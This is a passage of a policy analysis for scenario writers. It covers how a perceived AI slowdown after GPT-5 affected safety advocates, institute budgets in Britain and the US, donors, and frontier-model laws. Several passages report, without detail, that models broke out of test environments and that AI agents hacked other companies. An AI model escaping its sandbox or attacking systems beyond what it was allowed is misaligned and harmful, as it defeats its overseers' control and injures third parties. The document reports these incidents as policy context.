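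| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models | Strengthens rules | Yes; the legislature passed it in June |

Advocates won some of these fights while talk of a slowdown was at its height. On 3 December, Transformer's editor wrote that the AI industry was "fighting a losing battle" to override state laws. In June, before the launch, the editor had suggested that the AI safety movement was losing every major policy fight. By the editor's account, advocates were doing better during the perceived stall than before it.

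Lovely linked the launch to the H20 decision, which he said came shortly after Sacks's post. But Nvidia had announced in mid-July, more than three weeks before the launch, that the government had promised it licences to sell the chip. Mowshowitz's general objection was that "causation doesn't run backwards in time". He noted that the administration had made selling American chips a priority months earlier and had already struck a deal with the United Arab Emirates on that basis. He thought GPT-5 was only the administration's "latest talking point".

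The H200 decision is harder to dismiss. It went well beyond what the administration had allowed before the launch, and officials who no longer expected AGI soon would have seen less danger in selling China better chips. A think tank researcher told the *Financial Times* that August that the government's approach to exports probably reflected a changed belief about a fast take-off. But Nvidia had commercial reasons to press for it, and the government took a share of the revenue, so the decision would make sense even if nobody had changed their mind about AGI.

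Some evidence suggests the belief also reached people who had not taken a side. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate in Washington, reported that many people there who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. A lasting loss of trust might start among people like these, but Kasten didn't describe any of them changing a vote or a budget. The case for an effect on policy would be stronger with an example of a legislator who supported safety rules before August and stopped supporting them because of GPT-5.

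### How the belief in a slowdown ended

In early February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released major new models on the same day, both much better at programming and at long unsupervised tasks. By then Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. 80,000 Hours, which had published an explanation of the pessimism weeks earlier, added an update saying that experts were shortening their timelines again. It warned that opinion had probably swung too far in 2025 and was now swinging too far the other way.

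Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, changed their dates too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure the pair later raised to 75 per cent.

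A much larger change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed and guessed that AI itself caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

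In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the public and superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

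He had also forecast that models would score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. So when Krishnan wrote that timelines kept expanding, AI was about to end 2025 ahead of what a relatively optimistic forecaster had expected for the end of 2026.

The largest error was about research mathematics. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers found a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formal validation could take several years. Schmidt was one of the few who had expected rapid progress of this kind, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

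Todd was scoring some of his own forecasts and has argued for years that AGI could come soon, though he is frank about his misses. His results support the advocates' view of capability more than their view of danger, since a model can master mathematics without trying to take over the world. Sacks's doubts about job losses have also held up so far, as Todd notes that large effects on employment have yet to appear.

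### Whether the critics changed their minds

Sacks kept up his opposition to advocates and safety rules. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it (Fortune 2025). In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race (Fortune 2026). That August he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license drivers (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*).

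By September 2026 models had far surpassed GPT-5, and Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). In August 2025 he had mainly argued that the forecasts were wrong. A year later he was attacking the advocates' motives, and new test results can't disprove claims about motives.

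This suggests that Sacks's opposition to regulation never depended on GPT-5. His views are consistent, since someone can expect powerful AI and still think that regulation would do more harm than good. Krishnan was due to leave his White House post in June 2026 (South China Morning Post, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position*, 2026), so he was no longer there to defend his claim when the autumn's results arrived.

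People whose reputations depend on forecasting changed their minds more readily. *AI 2027* pushed its forecast dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had complained that models were becoming more impressive much faster than they were becoming useful, but by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A scenario in which progress resumes should therefore not assume that everyone who dismissed the warnings will admit they were wrong. Forecasters might, but a politician can find another reason to oppose the same rules.

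### From six months to several years

Scenario writers can use the timing of the 2025 reactions with some confidence. A senior official declared the warnings wrong within two days, and another went further within about a month. Before the end of the year, critics were treating longer timelines as another failure. None of them waited for a warning's predicted date to pass. In a real stall, opponents would probably react at least as quickly, and they would have better evidence.

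The perceived slowdown of 2025 is a much weaker guide to the third or fourth year of a stall. Advocates in 2025 could tell doubters to wait for the next model, and within six months they had one to point to. In a long stall, each new model would strengthen their critics' argument. Investment also kept rising in 2025, so the episode provides no evidence of how donors and finance ministries would behave after a crash. Nobody seems to have surveyed the same officials before and after the launch, so it is unknown how much trust advocates lost even in those six months.

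The United States is also a poor place to look for lost trust in advocates, because the Trump administration already opposed much of what they wanted. A government that had based its AI policy on their warnings would have more trust in them to lose. If its ministers changed course during a stall, observers could more plausibly attribute the change to the failed forecasts.

A stall beginning in early 2027 would also leave the *AI 2027* team more exposed than it was in 2025. The team had moved its dates later and then earlier again, and in November 2026 it gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If that had not happened by January 2028, critics could point to a forecast whose date had passed, as well as the old headlines about backpedalling. Mowshowitz thought the team was right to shorten its timelines, but he put the chance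 of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent. He advised against any plan that relied on the crucial events happening that year and had no fallback.

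## Working out what a stall would do to safety funding

David Sacks declared the warnings wrong within two days, but governments set budgets months or years ahead, often for reasons that have little to do with AI. To describe a believable cut, a writer needs to know how much money an institute has, when the next funding decision is due, and what other pressures the decision-makers face.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

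The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The science and technology department that housed it planned to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, a 9 per cent cut, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). Of the nine budget lines in the plan, only the institute's and Britain's contribution to EU programmes were due to fall in 2026/27.

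DSIT published these figures in October 2025, when many people thought AI progress was slowing, but nothing in the plan suggests that GPT-5 was the reason for the cut. The Treasury had fixed the department's overall budget in June, before GPT-5 launched. The flat £60 million is also a further cut in real terms, which no minister will have to announce. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, it will buy about 6 per cent less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27.

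HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) later promised the institute an additional £120 million, without saying over how many years. If the money is spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year until April 2030, when its funding would drop back to £60 million unless the government renewed the extra money. Newspapers could then truthfully report a 40 per cent cut even if no minister had changed their mind about AI.

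A cut could also come sooner, because DSIT reserved the right to move money between years and to "deprioritise" spending that wasn't delivering what it expected. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business and trade department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). The ministers deciding on a cut may therefore feel little attachment to a plan they inherited.

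Ministers could shrink or close the institute without passing a law, because no Act of Parliament created it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, points out that the institute isn't a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say the institute's access to unreleased models has already been under threat. During a stall, a struggling company might stop sparing engineers to help government testers, and the institute would then get less done even if its budget stayed the same.

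The institute has also become more closely associated with the warnings. On 30 November 2026 Burnham read MPs part of a letter from the institute, which said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute described how far this process would go as "highly uncertain", so a stall wouldn't prove the letter wrong. But ministers might remember the warning better than the caveat, much as officials did with the warnings about pathogens.

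### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's budget at $11 million for the 2026 financial year and report that the Trump administration wants to raise it to $28 million for 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calculates that the request would cut the Commerce Department as a whole by 12.4 per cent.

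CAISI could therefore more than double in size while the agency around it shrinks. An austerity drive won't necessarily affect every organisation equally, so a scenario in which an institute is cut while neighbouring organisations grow would need a separate explanation for that cut.

A request is also only the start of the process. The American financial year begins on 1 October, but President Trump didn't sign the 2026 funding for these agencies until 23 January 2026. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November that senators had yet to amend and vote on. When Congress is late, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's spending. During a stall, CAISI could miss a $17 million increase simply because Congress failed to agree on a budget.

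CAISI has no law of its own to protect it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. The law would make the centre harder to abolish, but authorisation only permits Congress to fund it, and the separate committees that allocate money could still give it very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* praises the centre's tests of AI models but calls its funding "precarious" and puts it at about a tenth of its British counterpart's.

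A small body can also lose direction without a funding cut. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If a director resigned like this during a stall in 2029, observers would probably blame the stall.

One task planned for the larger CAISI is "assessing the state of AI progress". An honest assessment during a stall could weaken the case for the centre's growth, but any effect would take time to reach its budget. In June 2026 NIST was already working on its request for the financial year that starts in October 2027, about 16 months ahead. If officials accepted in early 2028 that AI had stalled, the first ordinary budget request to reflect it would probably be the one for the year starting in October 2029, though Congress could act faster.

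### New names and narrower mandates

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how both institutes' names lost the word "Safety" in 2025. Britain replaced the word with "Security" in February, just after a summit in Paris at which Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The British institute also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation.

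The American institute got its present name a few months later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Its new duties included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed spreading AI through the American economy and tracking competition with China among the centre's focus areas.

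These changes happened while AI was advancing quickly, and both governments acted before the disappointing launch of GPT-5. If the same changes had come two years into a stall, they would look like a clear case of backlash against AI risk advocates. Kraus blames them on the Trump administration's influence, competition between countries, lobbying by AI companies and AI's growing record of success. That last cause is almost the opposite of a stall, and it mattered because governments that saw money to be made from AI were less inclined to dwell on its dangers.

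American politics can't explain all of it either. France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then turned against the idea in late 2023, about a year before Trump won his second term. Between France's proposal and its reversal, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the cost of complying with the Act could kill the company.

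The new names didn't lead to lasting cuts. Kraus wrote in August 2025 that efforts to reduce AI risks were becoming the exception, but by the following summer the Trump administration was asking for more money for CAISI. In October 2026 Britain promised its institute the extra £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the British money to security incidents in which companies had lost control of models during tests. If alarm about such incidents fades during a stall, governments could withdraw the funding.

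In a scenario where a government renames its AI safety institute or narrows its mandate during a stall, the same ministers might have done so anyway. The stall is a better explanation if they defended the old mandate while AI was improving and gave the lack of progress as their reason for changing it.

### Donors with money in AI

Campaign groups and independent safety researchers depend heavily on a few rich donors. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another major donor is Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. They haven't promised it all to AI safety, but their donations could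 make the field more dependent on AI shares.

As Benjamin Todd warned, a crash in AI shares would leave donors who hold them with less to give, even if they still trusted the advocates. A private company's shares are also hard to sell, so a crash before Anthropic's planned share sale could leave some of these donors' pledges unpaid for years.

A stall would hurt some donors more than others. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute received a very large gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Cryptocurrency wealth doesn't depend directly on AI, but it might not be much safer, because investors often sell all their riskiest assets in a panic.

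Some government programmes also rely on private money. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, had reached £27 million by February 2026 with help from outside partners. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. During a slump, a company with idle chips could provide such credits cheaply, unless it went bankrupt.

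Governments would struggle to replace safety research if companies stopped funding it, as they do in "Slow Burn". The think tank Chatham House notes that the £100 million over two years that Britain originally committed to its AI safety institute was less than the major AI companies spend in a week.

### Separating the causes of a cut

A hypothetical example shows how to estimate how much of a fall in funding lost credibility could explain. Suppose a research body receives 100 from the government and 60 from donors, and half of the donor money comes from people whose giving rises and falls with AI share prices. Those prices then fall by 60 per cent, the government cuts public spending in general by 20 per cent, and the body's income falls from 160 to 100.

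| Cause | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI shares | 60% of 30 | 18 |
| General spending cut | 20% of 100 | 20 |
| Everything else | 60 − 18 − 20 | 22 |

Lost credibility can explain at most 22 of the 60, a little over a third. It probably explains less, because "everything else" also includes cuts by a minister who still trusts the body but thinks the danger has receded, and by a donor who has become more interested in malaria. Attributing the whole loss to failed warnings would treat cuts caused by the crash and the austerity drive as evidence of distrust.

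It helps to find out who withdrew the remaining 22. If the government did, it cut its grant from 100 to 58, or by 42 per cent, while other public bodies lost 20 per cent. That would suggest ministers had singled the body out, but it would not explain why. Their letters and speeches might show whether they thought that AI had become less urgent or that the researchers had misled them.

Donors don't always cut their giving as soon as they become poorer. Suppose the donors with AI shares base their gifts on their average wealth over three years. In the first year after the crash, that average would fall by only 20 per cent, and the body would lose 6. The loss would grow to 12 in the second year and 18 in the third. If donors who followed this rule withdrew nearly everything within months, falling wealth would be a poor explanation.

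The total could also fall by less than the known causes predict. If the body had lost only 30, someone must have protected it from 8 of the expected losses. That would be weak evidence of continued trust, which a writer could use in a scenario where advocates keep powerful allies through the slump.

The effect of the same crash would depend on how a body is funded. A campaign group that took no government money and got half its income from donors with AI shares would lose 30 per cent of its income, even if nobody trusted it any less. Britain's institute gets its core budget from taxpayers, so falling share prices would affect it mostly indirectly, through lower tax revenue or a government bailout that left less money for everything else.

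### Why an institute might survive

Safety institutes would still have work to do if AI capability stalled at its current level. A British minister told Parliament in October 2025 that the AI Security Institute studies cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Existing models can help people hack computers or commit fraud. More people would gain access to such models during a stall, because companies keep releasing open-weight models, which the committee of MPs warns are hard to control after release.

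CAISI's supporters could make a similar case. It plans to test AI systems for cyber and chemical-biological threats and to examine Chinese models for weaknesses. Governments usually keep checking a rival's technology even after it stops improving. The bill to put CAISI into law would rename it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation" (House Science Committee, 2026). The shift from safety to security, which Kraus counted as part of a retreat, could save these institutes in a stall.

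This argument is much stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Researchers who study how people might lose control of far more capable systems would find it harder to explain why their work couldn't wait. Even in cybersecurity, an institute would have fewer new models to test, and a fifth round of tests on much the same model would probably find less than the first. A finance ministry could reasonably ask whether the institute still needed 100 technical staff.

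The work could also continue elsewhere. The British package that gave the institute £120 million also included £70 million for a new centre to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems and £60 million for AI-based cyber defences. Ministers looking for savings could move the institute's cybersecurity testers to the new centre, send its biologists to the biosecurity lab and close what was left. They could truthfully say they had kept most of the staff, but there might be nobody left to notice when the models started improving again.

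A slump could make it easier for the institute to keep good staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it pays less than private companies, which would matter less if those companies were laying off researchers. Even with a smaller budget, the institute might recruit better staff than it could during the boom, if ministers let it hire.

If a stall began in early 2027, British cuts might plausibly start with a hiring freeze in 2028, mainly in research on loss of control. The extra £120 million could then run out in 2030 without being renewed, leaving the British institute with £60 million a year and a narrower mandate. In the US, CAISI's funding might simply stay near $11 million because Congress kept extending old budgets. Closing either institute would take something beyond a stall, such as a new government that had promised to abolish it or a scandal over its testing.

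## Working out which frontier-model rules could be weakened

British ministers could close the AI Security Institute without a vote in Parliament, but most frontier-model rules are laws, which only certain bodies can weaken, through set procedures. A scenario in which "governments scrap AI safety rules" doesn't identify the body or the procedure, so a reader can't tell whether it could happen.

A government can weaken a rule in at least five ways. The table lists them from most to least visible, with rough time estimates based on the cases discussed below.

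| Way | Who can do it | How long it takes | First sign to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature that passed the law | One to three years | Somebody publishes a repeal bill |
| Delay | The same legislature | Six months to a year | A regulator or standards body misses a deadline |
| Override | A higher level of government, such as the US Congress | One to several years | A national bill offers "uniform" rules in place of a "patchwork" |
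| Non-enforcement | The agency in charge, or the politicians above it | No time at all | An investigation goes quiet |
| Outdated thresholds | Nobody needs to act | Two to five years | A review of the threshold comes late or changes nothing |

### The rules in December 2026

The EU has the strongest rules in force. Duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

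In the United States, the only binding frontier-model laws are state laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they follow safety best practices and to report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers, and the state attorney general enforces its civil penalties, according to TechBriefly (2025). New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, imposes similar publication and incident-reporting duties and takes effect in January 2027.

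The federal government relies on companies' cooperation. Since June 2026, an executive order has asked them to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron (2026), *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Under a September accord with the government, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire (2026), *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so it could lapse without a repeal.

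*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals in Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest and has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow.

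### Repeal and delay

Repealing the EU AI Act would be slow because it would need a new Commission proposal, then agreement from the Parliament and the member states' governments. The Act itself took about three years, from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to publication of the final version in July 2024. California can move faster. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and signed that September, and a repeal could be as quick if both houses and the governor wanted it. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, leaves office in January 2027, so a writer would have to decide what his successor thinks of it.

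There is no federal law to repeal. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the MONITOR Act's sponsor will have to reintroduce it whether or not AI progress stalls. The bill's expiry would therefore not be evidence of a backlash. Even popular bills move slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

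Delaying rules is easier, and the EU has already done it once. The Commission proposed an amendment to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and the member states' governments had given their final approval by the end of June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment moved the start of the rules for many high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products now start in August 2028. The amendment did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so it is only a precedent for weakening frontier-model rules.

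Late technical standards and political concern about cost caused the delay, which had little to do with anyone's forecasts. European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline to produce standards for high-risk systems, then a second one in August. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, recalls talk of "simplification" and of protecting Europe's competitiveness. She thinks the Act demands too much and complains that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought Brussels time. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendment also tightened the law in places, for instance by restricting the use of AI to make intimate deepfakes without consent.

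A writer could imagine a similar delay for frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to a Code of Practice instead. According to the European Parliament timeline, only a formal standard lets a developer presume that it complies with the law. Two years into a stall, companies could argue that fines should wait until such standards exist, and officials could agree without accusing anyone of raising a false alarm.

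New laws are also easy to delay if they take a long time to start. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, almost two years into a stall that started in early 2027. Companies could ask for a postponement before they ever had to comply.

### Override from Washington

President Trump's order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws that were "more than minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list them. California had the most to lose, having passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state (The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025)). But only Congress or the courts can cancel a state law, and a president can't do it by decree (Techdirt's *Trump Pretends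 To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025)). Six months later, states had introduced more AI bills than in the year before (The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026)).

Over 2026 the proposals in Congress moved away from override:

- In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
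- In July, both became sponsors of the first FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state law more narrowly. A release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte still praised uniform standards over fifty different sets of rules.
- In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
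- By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The shift happened while AI was improving fast and models were causing alarming incidents. A stall could reverse it, but the 2026 election results limit when that could happen. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Until January 2029, an override would have to pass a Democratic Congress and would probably need Trump's signature. A writer who wants a clean override should set it after the 2028 elections and say who won them.

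Before then, a trade is more plausible. Suppose Congress agreed in mid-2027 to federal audits in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws, as in the June draft. If AI then stalled and Congress never funded the auditors, developers would face neither federal audits nor the frozen state laws until mid-2030. Oversight would be weaker than before the deal, even if the legislators who voted to strengthen it had not changed their minds about the advocates.

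### Laws that stay on the books

A scenario in which an agency stops enforcing a law needs to establish how actively the agency enforced it before. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, moved fairly quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, although lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covered such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked both companies for more details.

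The next steps would be to evaluate a model, fine its developer or remove the model from the market. If AI progress stalls, the Office could stop at sending letters. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, since regulators rarely announce that they have given up, and the lawyers' objections offer a respectable reason for caution. Three campaign groups and several allies warned EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. If it doesn't, enforcement could decline without any decision to reduce it.

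A lack of penalties under SB 53 would also be ambiguous, because companies might be obeying the law. A better first sign of weakening would be California's attorney general deciding not to pursue a company that reported a serious incident late or not at all.

Thresholds can weaken a law even if everyone enforces it properly. Many frontier-model rules apply above a certain amount of training compute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ computing operations, and SB 53 applies from 10²⁶. CFG's estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute by about three each year implies that a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2027 would take about

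10²⁶ / 3³ = 3.7 × 10²⁴

operations in 2030. A developer could then match the best models of 2027 and fall below both lines. Algorithms might improve more slowly in a real stall, but even a doubling each year would bring the figure down to 1.25 × 10²⁵, well under California's line and only just above Europe's. The Commission can change its threshold or designate a smaller model as risky, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and in a stall fewer people would be looking.

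A slump could also exempt companies from rules that apply only above certain revenue or spending thresholds. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required annual independent audits of developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months. A hypothetical company that spends $600 million a year on AI development would have a three-year total of $1.8 billion. If it cut annual spending to $150 million, that total would fall to $1.35 billion after one year and $900 million after two. The audit requirement would then no longer apply, even if the company still offered the same models to the public.

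Thresholds can also be too low. The Center for AI Safety once proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which would have covered Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023 and that few people now consider dangerous. If advocates defend an old threshold during a stall, critics may quote proposals like this one. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, though the department could realistically recommend no change for three years in a row.

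### Did alarm cause an earlier backlash?

The Llama 2 example comes from Techdirt's *2024*, an essay by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She argues that advocates frightened politicians in 2023, used that fear to push for strict laws, and then suffered a backlash in 2024. If she is right, advocates' loss of credibility could undo rules even if AI progress doesn't stall.

Her main American example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers assess their models' risks, adopt safeguards and accept outside audits before release. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Academics and start-up founders objected, particularly to its liability provisions, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

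The veto is weak evidence that alarm backfired. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the ideas of public safety plans and incident reports but dropped the audits before release and the new board. He would have had little reason to sign it if he had stopped believing the warnings. However, the advocates asked for more in their first bill than he would accept, which may have set them back a year.

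Weiss-Blatt's European evidence is mostly about the burden of regulation. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the AI Act, said that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high". Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote that regulation was especially hard on young technology companies. Neither blames talk of extinction in the passages she quotes. She credits Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute with getting general-purpose models into the Act, but the EU began enforcing the duties for those models on schedule in August 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and advocates of what she calls "doomerism" had much less to do with those rules.

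Other causes explain at least as much. Companies lobbied against both laws, and France's turn against regulating general-purpose models followed complaints from Mistral. Weiss-Blatt herself notes that the change of government in Washington brought in officials who already favoured fewer rules. The effect of competition with China is harder to isolate, because politicians and companies both cite it when they oppose a law for other reasons.

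The events of 2026 also count against her claim. If alarm reliably produced a backlash, that year's much greater alarm should have badly set back regulation. Instead, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), it pushed Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to press congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The Trump administration also began asking to review models before release, without any change of president. But alarm did not produce a federal law, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump still opposed regulation in September.

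One difference between 2024 and 2026 is that in 2026 people could see something going wrong. At the end of 2024, a bipartisan House task force advised Congress against burdening developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk". By late 2026, models had broken out of test environments and hacked companies. This supports a narrower version of Weiss-Blatt's argument, that alarm hurts a law's chances when legislators can't point to any harm. A long stall with few incidents could bring those conditions back.

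### How a stall could strengthen rules

Public demand for AI regulation is very high now, before any stall. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI. In the same poll, 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

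The 91 per cent figure is less useful than it looks, because almost anyone can agree to "guardrails" when the question mentions no trade-offs, and the answer doesn't show how many people would base their vote on the issue. Distrust of company leaders might last longer, especially if those leaders had promised investors and workers a revolution that never came. But a stall might satisfy some of the public without any new law, since it would already give them a slowdown. A poll that Transformer published in December 2026 found that voters wanted the next president to back one.

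A stall could also reduce the companies' influence. Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 elections to far exceed what the industry spent in the midterms, and a crash would leave less of it to spend. But Schiff (2026), the MONITOR Act's sponsor, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" in September 2026. Some of that support might disappear once the companies struggled to afford compliance.

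The argument that America must not slow down because China won't would lose force if neither country's next model was likely to be much better. But it could get stronger first, because followers catch up when the leaders stop improving, and for a year or two headlines might report that Chinese models had drawn level. The argument would probably fade only after both countries had stalled for some time.

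Existing harms are the best reason to expect rules to last. Models that can hack a company in 2026 will still be able to in 2030. The sponsors' own arguments give a good idea of which proposals would survive a stall:

| Proposal | Reason its supporters give | Effect of a stall on that reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Models already escape tests and hack companies | Little, while incidents continue |
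| MONITOR Act | Experts' warnings, lost control of agents, and technology that changes very fast | The argument from speed fails; the others weaken more slowly |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | AI companies' staff asked for help to pace automated AI research | Most of it, if AI stops speeding up research |

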